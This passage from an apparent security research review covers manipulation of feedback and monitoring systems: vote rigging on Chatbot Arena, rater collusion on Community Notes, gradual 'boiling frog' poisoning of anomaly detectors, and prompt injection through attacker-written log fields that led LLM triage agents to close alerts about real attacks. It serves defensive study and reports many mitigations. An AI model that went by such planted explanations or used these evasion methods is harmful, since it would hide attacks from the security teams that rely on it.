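Approvals can also do damage without retraining a model or misstating anything. In *The Like Trap*, Xing, He and Li (2026) studied AI agents that manage a person's social media account. The agent likes some of the posts in its feed, and the recommendation system uses those likes to choose what to show it next. In their setup, a post's score is its similarity to the user's profile, multiplied by one plus its average similarity to the last five posts the agent liked. A post that closely resembles those five can therefore score almost twice as high as it would on its profile match alone.

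Xing and colleagues simulated 50 users for 400 rounds each. The attacker added 200 posts to a pool of 2,000 ordinary ones at the start and did nothing afterwards. With each of six language models, the attacker's posts gradually filled much of the feed. Even the group of these posts with the weakest match to the user's profile filled half of the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds. Between 48 and 68 of the attacker's 200 posts became candidates for the feed even though they matched the profile too weakly to qualify on that basis, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, showed a similar pattern.

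Two of the six models liked the attacker's posts about as often as ordinary ones, but their feeds still shifted. A person who checked the likes one at a time might have found nothing wrong. The likes were genuine and the models had not changed, so the attack worked by changing the record, which then changed the cases the agent saw later. A triage system would have a similar weakness if its past approvals decided which alerts it received, because more and more of its record would come from the kind of case it already approved.

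The study has limits. The attacker knew the target user's profile, each simulation had only one user, and Xing and colleagues left out popularity and recency, which real platforms use. They tested one type of recommendation system and no defences. They found that giving past likes more weight brought the later groups of posts into the feed sooner, which suggests that a weaker link between approvals and future cases would slow the attack.

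### Votes that rank models and grant permissions

On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95 per cent of the time, and so could vote for or against a chosen model. Votes change the models' ranks but not the models themselves, so such an attack affects only the record.

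In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, an attacker needed fewer than 1,000 votes to move a high-ranked model by one place. Models with few votes were easier to move. The lowest-ranked model in the simulation rose four places with 381 votes, while the fifth-ranked model needed 3,127 to do the same. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also replayed about 1.7 million votes and found that a few hundred new votes could improve a model's rank. In January 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt to rig the leaderboard.

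On X, formerly Twitter, public ratings affect what some AI systems may do. X's Community Notes programme lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and it now accepts notes from AI systems too. According to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*, these AI writers have to earn the ability to write through their contributions. They can also lose it if users do not find their notes helpful (Tech Edition, 2025). Columbia Journalism Review reports that eight AI accounts write between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes that the public sees each day.

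X knows that a simple majority vote would be easy to capture. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes how the algorithm looks for notes that people with opposing views both rate as helpful. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is how generous raters are overall, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term is large and positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The algorithm estimates these numbers from the ratings and publishes a note only if iₙ is above 0.4 and the note's lean, fₙ, is between −0.5 and 0.5. When only one side praises a note, the algorithm attributes most of that praise to the last term, so iₙ rises little.

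*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's open-source code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When about 20 per cent of the raters worked together to mark down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm published none of that side's helpful notes. Notes from the other side were unaffected. If the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate according to their side, a much smaller group, in some cases only 5 per cent of raters, could do nearly as much damage.

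None of these sources describes anyone rigging ratings to get an AI writer promoted or removed, and Truong and colleagues did not simulate AI writers. But a group that can hide a writer's helpful notes could probably also make that writer lose its permission. Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* points out that AI contributors on X can write notes but cannot rate them, so they at least cannot vote for their own promotion.

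### What a certificate of robustness promises

A certificate of robustness proves that no attacker within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage, whereas experiments can only show that particular attacks fail. Earlier certificates mostly assumed an attacker who corrupts a dataset once, before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) covers an attacker who watches the system learn and adapts at every step, which is a more realistic assumption for a service that keeps learning from its users.

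In their model, the system has parameters θ and updates them each time it receives a data point. With probability ε the attacker chooses the point from a limited set of values, and otherwise it comes from honest data. The attacker tries to make the system's loss ℓ(θ) as high as possible on average over the long run. Bose and colleagues prove that, for any function λ of the parameters, this average cannot exceed the largest possible value of

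ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where θ′ stands for the parameters after the next update and E for the expected value. The largest value is over all parameters and all the attacker's choices. The proof rests on a simple idea. Once the process has settled down, λ is on average the same after an update as before it, so adding the expected change in λ does not affect the average loss. And an average cannot be larger than the largest value. Since every λ gives a valid bound, the defender can search for the one that gives the lowest.

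The value of such a guarantee depends on how many verdicts the trust score averages. Suppose the score is a running average of verdicts that count as 0 or 100, and each verdict has a 2 per cent chance of being false. The attacker can then move the long-run average by at most two points, whichever false verdicts they choose. But if a promotion rule uses only the last 50 verdicts, there is an 8 per cent chance that at least three of them are false, which could move the score by six points.

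The certificate also relies on strong assumptions, including that the attacker's share of the data stays fixed, although in practice attackers decide how many ratings to send. Bose and colleagues worked out usable bounds only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which are far simpler than a language model. They tested poisoning rates of 1 to 5 per cent on image classification, and none of the attacks they tried did more damage than the certificate allowed. They also applied the method to a simple model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answer, but left deep learning from human feedback to future work. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which suggests that a small ε may offer little reassurance in that setting.

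The defences either hold the parameters close to zero or add random noise to each update, and both can make the system less accurate on honest data, even when nobody attacks. Bose and colleagues choose the settings that minimise the loss on clean data plus κ times the certified bound. A higher κ gives more protection but more ordinary errors. The paper presents the measured trade-off mainly in graphs and doesn't give a summary figure for lost accuracy.

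### Weighting raters by reliability

A more practical defense is to trust some raters more than others. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system that gives each spam reporter a trust level. Users gain trust by reporting spam early and in agreement with other trusted users, and lose it by reporting spam as legitimate. The system blocks a message once the combined trust of its reporters is high enough.

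They tested it on 30 days of real reports from a large email provider. A group of 34,803 trusted users, less than 1 per cent of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8 per cent of the spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter. For more than a third of the campaigns, their reports came at least a day earlier on average than everyone else's. However, the 43.8 per cent figure includes campaigns that only one trusted user reported. When the system required several trusted reports, which Zheleva and colleagues consider more realistic, it caught significantly fewer campaigns.

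The real data also included no known attempts to game the system, so Zheleva and colleagues simulated malicious users separately. They concluded that the damage would stay within reasonable limits unless an attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts. They also recognised that a patient attacker could earn trust by behaving well and then abuse it. A longer trial period means this attack requires more effort, but it keeps new honest users out for longer.

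Honest people can lose influence when a system rewards agreement. For example, some users regard a shop's newsletter as spam and others want to read it, so the system will treat some of them as unreliable. This could be a serious problem in a track record, because a reviewer who is alone in noticing an AI system's subtle mistake will disagree with everyone else and could lose influence despite being right.

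Weighting can also fail suddenly. Community Notes ignores raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's decisions. In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, this filter worked well while fewer than 10 per cent of raters were bad, but it stopped working at about 12 per cent, even though the bad raters were not coordinating. There were now enough of them to shift the consensus that the filter judged them against, and from then on every note the algorithm published was unhelpful.

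Even when every simulated rater was honest, the scheme usually left more than 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished. In a smaller test in which every rater rated every note, it left only 1.3 per cent unpublished. A platform with millions of users cannot have everyone rate every note, but an organisation with a few reviewers could have them all judge the same sample of cases.

### Limiting what one account can do

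Providers can also limit each account's influence. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can add to the training data, or giving each further report from the same user less weight. Attackers respond by using more accounts. Bursztein says these limits, now common across the industry, are a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and IP addresses.

Limits on votes per account still help, because accounts cost money. If an attack needs N votes and each account may cast m, the attacker needs N/m accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack on a leaderboard with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the models' answers. Chatbot Arena has always had some defences, and its operators have been adding others, such as logins.

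Each of these measures affects honest users too. One suggestion is to set the limit at the median user's number of queries, which would restrict about half of all honest users. A login makes fake accounts more expensive, but people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous, which would slightly change what the votes measure. The leaderboard study also tested a statistical check for unusual voting patterns, using a threshold that would wrongly flag about one honest user in a hundred. The check caught attackers who otherwise voted at random but missed those who imitated ordinary preferences. Adding noise to the published rankings made imitation harder, but it also made the rankings less accurate for everyone else.

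Even a very accurate detector can shut out many people when it checks a large number of accounts. The method that Ramachandran and colleagues developed had a false positive rate of only 0.17 per cent, but at that rate it would wrongly flag 170,000 of 100 million honest accounts.

None of this helps much in a security operations centre, where the verdicts come from a small number of employees with genuine accounts. An outsider has to mislead the reviewers through the evidence, or wait until they are too tired to check it properly. If the same log misleads several of them, a system that gives more weight to reviewers who agree with each other will trust them more.

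### Waiting before feedback counts

Waiting before using a rating gives the provider time to find out that the accounts behind it are fake. There is little direct evidence on how long the delay should be or how many attacks it would stop. A better-developed version is to collect feedback as usual but delay deploying the model trained on it. Bursztein recommends running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on the new one's output, to see how much the results differ. The new classifier should also pass a test on a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content before it goes live. REFINE's triage agent has to pass a similar check before it is allowed to close more alerts on its own.

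Such a check can find damage only in the areas it covers. When Hillel and colleagues put false statements directly into the training data to see how much damage was possible, the model chose the false answer 97 per cent of the time, but its general knowledge score fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.

Feedback that is valuable because it is early loses value when a system waits to use it. The trusted spam reporters were useful largely because they sent 92 per cent of their reports within a day of receiving the message. Community Notes publishes a note only after it has enough agreement, which took an average of 26 hours. By then, most people who would see the post had already seen it. People whose notes never appear are also less likely to keep contributing, according to research that Truong and colleagues cite.

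If a provider ignored user feedback and had another language model judge the answers, the track record would be safe from false ratings by the public, but it could miss mistakes that honest users had already reported. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found that models fixed the problems users had complained about significantly more often when they could see the complaints. When a fix was possible only because of the feedback, the language models acting as judges often preferred the worse answer.

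## Slow drift in detectors that relearn what is normal

An anomaly detector builds its model of normal behaviour from the activity it monitors, without human ratings. An outsider who sends the right data for long enough may change what the detector treats as normal, so that it no longer flags activity it would once have flagged.

This kind of drift is hard to see in a triage system's track record, which contains only the cases that reach the system. If the detector raises no alert for an event, the triage system never makes a decision about it that reviewers could check. The triage system's score can therefore stay high while the detector gets worse.

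### Why detectors retrain

A detector that never retrained would soon be out of date. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, point out that network traffic depends strongly on the time of day, and that a computer's low-level operations depend on which programs are running. Industrial plants change too. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite an experiment with two sets of recordings made at different times on the same testbed. The testbed's behaviour had changed so much that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one. Retraining on recent data solved the problem.

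Nobody can check all that recent data by hand. A natural safeguard is to leave out anything that raised an alert. This keeps sudden changes out of the training data but lets gradual ones in, and it has to, because legitimate change is often gradual. "Boiling frog" poisoning takes advantage of this. The attacker changes the data too gradually for the detector to flag any single step, and each round of retraining makes the next step look normal. The name comes from the fable of a frog that stays in a pot because the water heats up slowly. (People who watch alarms for a living can adapt in much the same way.)

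The attacker doesn't need access to the detector. Kloft and Laskov compare the attacker to someone who has permission to add to the training data but not to rewrite it. Anyone who can send traffic to a monitored server can add to that data.

### A slow build-up on a backbone network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) gave an early demonstration with traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset. Four patterns were enough to describe normal traffic on the network's links, and the detector raised an alert when too much of the traffic did not fit them.

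The simulated attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic across the network unnoticed. During the week before, while the detector was collecting its training data, the attacker added traffic at one compromised node so the detector would learn to treat large swings as normal. With clean training data, the detector missed 4 per cent of floods. When the added traffic averaged 4 per cent on the affected links, it missed twice as many, and at 10 per cent it missed 24 per cent.

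In the boiling frog version, the attacker raised the volume by 5 per cent each week for three weeks. A flood then had a 50 per cent chance of passing unnoticed. Three increases of 5 per cent compound to about 16 per cent, so the attacker ended up adding more traffic than in the one-week attack. But each week looked much like the one before, and the detector could compare it only with recent weeks.

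Rubinstein and colleagues found that adding more patterns to the model did not protect it. Their 2009 paper *Antidote* evaluated three poisoning schemes and developed a defence for the same kind of detector. The defence replaces ordinary PCA with a version from robust statistics, a field that looks for estimates that a few extreme values cannot distort. The median, unlike the mean, is such an estimate. Poisoning had much less effect on the robust detector than on the original.

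These results are now history, and the percentages belong to particular attacks on one detector and one network.

### How far hostile data can move an average

Kloft and Laskov looked for limits that would hold whatever the attacker sent. They studied a very simple detector that several well-known intrusion detection systems have used. It represents each event as a point in space, with similar events close together. For example, the point for a web request can record which short strings of characters the request contains. The detector stores n points and calculates their average. If a new point lies within a fixed distance, called the radius, of that average, the detector accepts it as normal and learns from it. Otherwise, it raises an alert and discards the point.

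An attacker who wants the detector to accept a point outside the radius has to move the average towards it. The detector learns only from points within one radius of the average, so a single hostile point can shift an average of m points by at most about 1/m of a radius.

What happens next depends on the detector's memory. If it keeps all its data, m grows with every new point and each hostile point has less effect than the last. After i hostile points, the average has moved by at most

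1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

radii. If the detector drops an old point whenever it adds a new one, m stays at n and every hostile point can have the same effect, so the average can move i/n radii. With 1,000 stored points, an attacker needs at least this many hostile points:

| Shift in the average | All data kept | Old data dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 | 180 |
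| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

If a detector keeps all its data, the number of hostile points needed to shift it grows exponentially with the distance, though small shifts remain almost as easy as before. Keeping everything also defeats the purpose of retraining, because a detector that weights all its data equally responds more and more slowly to real changes.

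Kloft and Laskov considered three rules for which stored point a detector should drop when it adds a new one: the oldest, a random one, or the one most similar to the new point. In simulations of the last rule, the average still moved in proportion to the number of hostile points, even though the rule preserves variety in the stored data. When the data had many dimensions, the average moved even faster than under a simpler rule.

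So far, every new point has come from the attacker. In most real settings, honest data keep arriving as well, and they pull the average back. Suppose a share v of the new data is hostile and the average has already moved D radii. For a detector that drops old data, the next point then moves the average, in expectation, by at most

(1/n) × [v − (1 − v)D]

radii. The attacker's push, v, stays the same, but the pull of the honest data, (1 − v)D, grows as the average moves away from where it started. The two balance when D reaches v/(1 − v), and on average the shift never exceeds that.

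An attacker who supplies 10 per cent of the data can therefore cause a shift of at most 0.11 radii, however long they continue. With 1,000 stored points, the shift can reach about 59 per cent of that limit after 1,000 new points and 93 per cent after 3,000, and continuing beyond that adds very little. With 50 per cent of the data, the limit is one radius, and reaching two radii would take two-thirds of the data.

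In this model, the attacker's share of the points matters, but the total number of hostile points does not. Hillel and colleagues found nearly the reverse for chatbot ratings. The results probably differ because every honest point pulls an average back towards its old position, while most honest ratings do nothing to counteract the false ones.

### What the ceiling assumes

The proof of the ceiling assumes that the detector starts from clean data and keeps its radius fixed. It also assumes that the attacker can know exactly how the detector works and what it has learned, which makes the ceiling more cautious, since real attackers usually know less. Finally, it assumes that honest data stay centred on the original average. That is a problem because detectors retrain to keep up with changes in normal behaviour. If honest traffic happens to move in the direction the attacker wants, the average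 can move past the ceiling.

The simplest version also assumes that the detector accepts all honest data, even after the average has moved. In practice, some honest points would fall outside the radius, and the detector would reject them as anomalies. The honest data would then pull the average back less strongly, so the attacker would progress faster.

Kloft and Laskov turn this problem into a warning sign. If the average moves far enough to exclude honest data, false positives increase, and the defender can stop the learning or go back to an earlier safe state. Suppose the defender does so whenever the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points. The ceiling becomes

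[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With v at 10 per cent and α at 0.5 per cent, this is 0.117 radii instead of 0.111, so the safeguard weakens the original guarantee only slightly. This version of the proof also assumes that honest data are spread evenly on either side of the average along the direction of the attack.

### The limits on real web traffic

In the 2012 journal version of their paper, Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of web requests recorded at a German research institute, combined with 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make flawed software run harmful code. The exploits were quite similar to ordinary requests, so an attacker had to move the average by only 0.06 to 0.18 radii to make the detector accept them.

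Keeping all the data gives little protection at such short distances, as the first row of the table shows. An attacker who supplied all the new data to a detector with 250 stored points could succeed by replacing between 2 and 35 per cent of those points, depending on the exploit.

Honest traffic made the attack much harder. According to the formula, the attacker needed to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of all requests, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov tested both ends of that range in simulation. For the most distant exploit, which had the 15.2 per cent minimum, the attack failed at 14 per cent and succeeded at 16. For the nearest, which had the 5.5 per cent minimum, it failed at 4.5 and succeeded at 6. The formula therefore predicted the results well, at least for this detector and this traffic.

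On a busy public website, 5 per cent of all requests is a lot for one attacker to send, and Kloft and Laskov suggest that sending that many could be impractical. A quiet server is much less protected, because the same number of requests would be a larger share of its traffic. A detector may also keep a separate model of normal behaviour for each user or machine, in which case the attacker's share of the data behind each model is what matters. Someone who controls a single account could supply nearly all the data about that account, and at 90 per cent the ceiling is nine radii, which is too high to constrain the attacker much.

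### Conflicting results from industrial plants

An average is a crude model, and more complex models might be easier or harder to mislead. The best-studied examples are neural networks that monitor industrial plants. Most of these studies use an autoencoder, which compresses sensor readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them as closely as it can. Because it was trained on normal readings, it reconstructs them more accurately than unfamiliar ones, and a large error raises an alert.

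*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested whether gradual poisoning could make such a detector accept a dangerously false reading. For example, if a sensor reports that a full water tank is nearly empty, the plant will keep filling it until it overflows. The study used recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, which included 36 staged attacks, and chose ten that relied on false sensor readings. The simulated attacker could falsify a sensor and knew everything about the detector, including its retraining schedule. The detector retrained only on data that had not raised an alert.

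The detector resisted all ten attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai then scaled the attacks down, and reduced versions of four of them succeeded. Three of these failed once the detector tracked two more related sensors. The fourth had needed no poisoning because its error was already below the alert threshold, and it failed when the researchers halved the threshold.

They think the laws of physics explain much of this resistance. The level in a tank has to agree with the flow into it, so a detector that monitors both is hard to train to accept a change in only one. The network was also small, with enough parameters to learn how the sensors relate but too few to change its response to one false reading without also affecting its response to normal ones.

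Later in 2020, however, Kravchik and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result with the same plant. The original recordings contained the false readings but not the true ones behind them, so the researchers re-created seven of the ten attacks by altering normal data. All seven succeeded with the simpler of two poisoning methods. They also tested three of the seven with the alert threshold halved. Only one failed, and only when the detector examined longer stretches of data.

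The size of the false readings may explain part of the difference. Normal readings ran from 0 to 1, and one attack in the first study set a water level to 1.8. The re-created version of that attack changed the level by 1.0. Whatever the reason for the difference, the first study's result is not enough on its own to show that detectors of this kind resist poisoning.

Both studies used recorded data, which cannot react to an attack. A real plant has controllers that respond to false readings, and their response can make poisoning more conspicuous or shut the plant down too early. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore used a simulated chemical plant, a standard test case in control engineering. They designed four attacks that forced the plant to shut down. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73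 and 349 alerts during each attack. After poisoning, it raised none during three of the attacks, and during the fourth it raised alerts only immediately before the shutdown, too late to help.

This attacker again knew the detector in full and could repeat the simulation many times in preparation. In another 70 tests in the 2022 study, all on artificial data, the attacker knew less and prepared the poison for an autoencoder while the defender used a different type of neural network. The poison failed every time, although it reduced the defender's error by a similar amount. This is somewhat reassuring, but a defender shouldn't rely on the attacker's ignorance. Kloft and Laskov repeat an old principle of cryptography, that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

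### Settings that made poisoning harder

The industrial studies also tested defences, including lowering the alert threshold. This forced the attacker to use more poisoned data and made many attacks fail altogether. In the later 2020 study, the usual threshold was 0.2, and the researchers could reduce it to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the plant's recordings. A plant with noisier sensors might have less room to lower the threshold, because one that is too low produces false alarms, which carry their own risks.

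Examining longer stretches of data also helped, but it slightly reduced the detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.846 for single readings to 0.824 for stretches of 40.

The most promising defence was to run two detectors side by side, one covering short stretches of data and the other longer ones, and raise an alert if either found something wrong. An attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to hide a fairly large attack from the short-range detector alone and 5 to hide it from the long-range one. Hiding it from both was still possible but took 62. Poisoning that fits one detector's model of normal behaviour apparently makes it harder to fit the other's. The tests of this defence used only artificial data and only one of the paper's two poisoning methods.

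### Tools that look for drift

Some security tools look for drift because malware changes over time, which makes a classifier trained on last year's samples less reliable. A drift detector picks out the new samples that least resemble the training data and sends them to people for inspection. The classifier can then learn from the corrected examples.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), by Yang, Lie and Papernot at the University of Toronto, tests what happens when an attacker has to mislead both parts of such a system. The malware has to look harmless to the classifier and also stay out of the group that people inspect. In most of the tests, people could inspect only the 500 most unusual samples, which was about 8 per cent of the 6,212 new files in one dataset and about 12 per cent of the 4,103 in the other.

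The Toronto researchers studied backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker adds a mark to harmless training files so that the model learns to treat the mark as a sign that a file is harmless. The model may then classify malware with the same mark as harmless. The attacker knew only a tenth of the training data and could not mislabel any file.

More poison generally helps an attacker who only has to fool a classifier, but it sometimes made the attack less successful when the attacker also had to fool the drift detector. This happened in both datasets. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the autoencoder inside the drift detector. To reconstruct the poisoned files, the autoencoder must represent them differently from one another, and the region where it places typical harmless files doesn't have room for them all. It therefore places marked files further away, where they look unusual and attract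 a person's attention.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a second model with a different job can expose an attack on the first. The combined system still isn't immune, since the second model only reduced the attack's success rate from a higher level, which the attacker had reached with less poison. The study also provides little evidence about boiling-frog attacks, because the attacker added a distinctive mark to the training data for a single round of retraining. A patient attacker would spread small changes over many rounds and try to leave nothing distinctive.

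### Memory, adaptation and influence

A detector's designer has to choose how quickly the detector forgets old data. Under Kloft and Laskov's model, doubling the number of stored points doubles the number of hostile points an attacker needs, but it also makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes. The right memory length depends on how fast legitimate behaviour changes. A detector on a payroll server that does the same job every month can have a longer memory than one on a public website.

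Limiting the share of training data that any one source can supply is a better trade-off. It bounds the total shift and still lets the detector adapt quickly to a change that appears across many sources. Like a cap on each user's feedback, the limit works only as well as the organisation can tell which sources are independent.

Delaying retraining gives the defender a chance to notice a problem. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data for a period such as 24 hours, estimating the updated detector's false positive rate, and updating only if that rate is acceptable. They found 0.5 per cent a workable limit for their web traffic. An attack can pass unnoticed if the limit is too generous, but a detector with too strict a limit will almost never update and will gradually go out of date.

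A defender can also keep an old copy of the detector's model and compare the current one with it, which reveals accumulated change that a detector using only recent data would miss. Each step in the Abilene attack was a change of about 5 per cent from the week before, but the total change from the pre-attack baseline was about 16 per cent. The comparison can't show whether an attacker or a growing business caused the change, so someone still has to investigate.

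The theorems do not cover trust scores, although a score based on a rolling window also drops its old data. They concern a detector that measures distance from an average and does not learn from anything too far away. A trust score usually counts every verdict, however unusual, and one serious failure may cut an agent's permissions at once. An organisation therefore can't use the ceiling of v/(1 − v) to work out how far an outsider could move an agent's score. To estimate that, it would first need to know what share of the cases in the window one outsider could have supplied, and few published schemes record where their cases came from.

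## Alert triage by language models that read attacker-written data

When a detector raises an alert, some SOCs now leave the triage to a language model, which reads the log entries behind the alert. Much of the text in those entries comes from attackers.

### Why logs contain an attacker's words

A web server logs the time of each page request and the address it came from. It also logs what the visitor sent, such as the page requested, the text identifying their browser (the user agent) and any username they tried. Visitors can put almost any text in these fields. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that an attacker needs no special access to get such text into the logs, because servers log hostile requests by design. *Poisoning the SOC* (Seymour), a conference poster from the software company Salesforce, likewise describes the logs that security agents read as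 largely written by attackers.

The server has to keep this text because it is often the best evidence of an attack. A human analyst who sees an odd username knows that a stranger typed it, but a language model receives it in the same stream as its instructions.

### A better record and fewer attacks found

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how a triage model handles both real attacks and false alarms. The main experiments used a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 people, 35 log sources and about 415,000 logged events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Because Canale knew which events belonged to an attack, it was possible to count the attacks that nobody noticed,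 which a real security operations centre can't do.

Detection software combined weak signals about each person, machine or service into a risk score and raised an alert when the score was high enough. Over a day and a half it raised 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the 73 attacks. A language model then read each alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some background on the person or machine involved. The model had instructions to treat every field as untrusted data. If it judged an alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

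Canale tested two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the newer Gemini 4. An attack counts as erased if the detection software found it and the model then closed every alert about it.

| Triage | False positives a day | Alerts closed, of 59 that showed the model part of an attack | Attacks erased, of 39 detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 |
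| Flash-Lite with a fixed policy | 7.3 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 |

Without the fixed policy, the models removed about 90 per cent of the false positives and erased 31 to 44 per cent of the detected attacks. Most of the numbers visible to a SOC would have improved. Flash-Lite closed 45 false alarms and 31 alerts that showed it part of an attack. If nobody reopens closed alerts, all 76 count as successes because of verification bias. Among the alerts that reached analysts, the share concerning real attacks rose from 57 to 88 per cent. The share of all attacks that analysts heard about fell from 53 to 30 per cent, but only the simulator's records could show that.

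Both models cited only events that were in the alert, and on real attacks more than half of the events they cited belonged to the attack. Checking that the cited events exist would therefore not have caught the wrong closures.

Canale also simulated letting the model's verdicts trigger action. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. When the model could isolate machines and close alerts on its own, the median fell to 8.9 minutes and the workload to 6 reviews a day, but the SOC contained only 17 attacks. Two of the model's 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity. An organisation that measured only response time and workload would see a large improvement and miss the drop in contained attacks.

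These percentages come from one simulation, whose author also designed the attacks and the defences. It included about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would see. With fewer attacks, there would be fewer wrong closures, and a random check of closed alerts would be less likely to find one.

### Triage when nobody is trying to mislead the model

Language models also miss attacks for reasons unrelated to hostile text. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays recorded company logs and gives an agent one alert at a time. The agent has to search the logs itself before it closes or escalates the alert. The main test used 1,247 alerts, of which 225 concerned attacks. Five agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 but each organising its reasoning in a different common way, missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack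 alerts. The best of the five was still right about 93 per cent of the time, but most alerts were harmless, so an agent that closed everything would have been right 82 per cent of the time.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a reason to close an alert. One approach, which chooses each search based on the last result, closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3 per cent when at least one found something. But an empty result shows only that no records matched that query. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

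The researchers then built AIDA, a group of agents that needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. AIDA can close an alert only if it finds positive evidence that the activity was harmless or searches thoroughly enough to justify closing it. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. AIDA missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other approaches, which seems a modest amount of extra work for missing so few attacks.

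How much each part of AIDA contributed is less clear. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone did almost as well as the whole group, and the difference was small enough to be chance. The attacks were also rather uniform, since 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Nobody tried to mislead AIDA, although its rule lets it close an alert on positive evidence of harmless activity, which an outsider may be able to supply.

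*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that five other models, given extracts from system logs, tended to err in the opposite direction by being too suspicious. On one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all five attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 harmless extracts. These models received the evidence directly, so they could not mistake an empty search for a sign that nothing was wrong, which may explain part of the difference. A score based mainly on false positives would demote Gemini 2.5 Pro here and promote a model that closes alerts about real attacks.

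### Explanations work better than instructions

Canale first tested fixed text that orders the model to close an alert. It mostly didn't work. Flash-Lite closed one attack alert because of the text, and Gemini 4 closed none.

An attacker who adapted did much better. Canale had a second language model write text for attacker-controlled fields, see the verdict and try again, up to eight times against Flash-Lite and four against Gemini 4. The percentages below exclude attacks that the triage model had already closed without any added text.

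| Model | Closed with no added text | Closed after one try | Closed after all tries | After all tries, with the fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% | 8% |

The attacker-written text that worked offered a plausible explanation for the suspicious activity and contained no instructions. Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't stop such text from working, because an explanation is data, and a triage model is supposed to consider whether suspicious activity has an innocent cause.

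A real outsider would rarely see the model's verdicts, so the results after several tries apply to an unusually well-informed attacker. The results after one try don't depend on feedback, and they are still worrying. However, more than 80 per cent of the attempts led the model to call the activity malicious, and Canale suggests that defenders treat such probing as a warning sign in itself.

Pandey and Bhujang ran a simpler experiment with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and synthetic log entries. To the malicious entries they added one of four kinds of text: direct instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, or instructions made to look like encoded data. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested all 48 combinations of the four kinds of text, three tasks and four defences, each with 120 malicious entries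 and 80 harmless ones. They counted an attack as successful if the model labelled a malicious entry harmless, played it down in a summary or advised doing nothing.

| Defence | False authority, when labelling | Imitated structure, when summarising | Average of all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking plus a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
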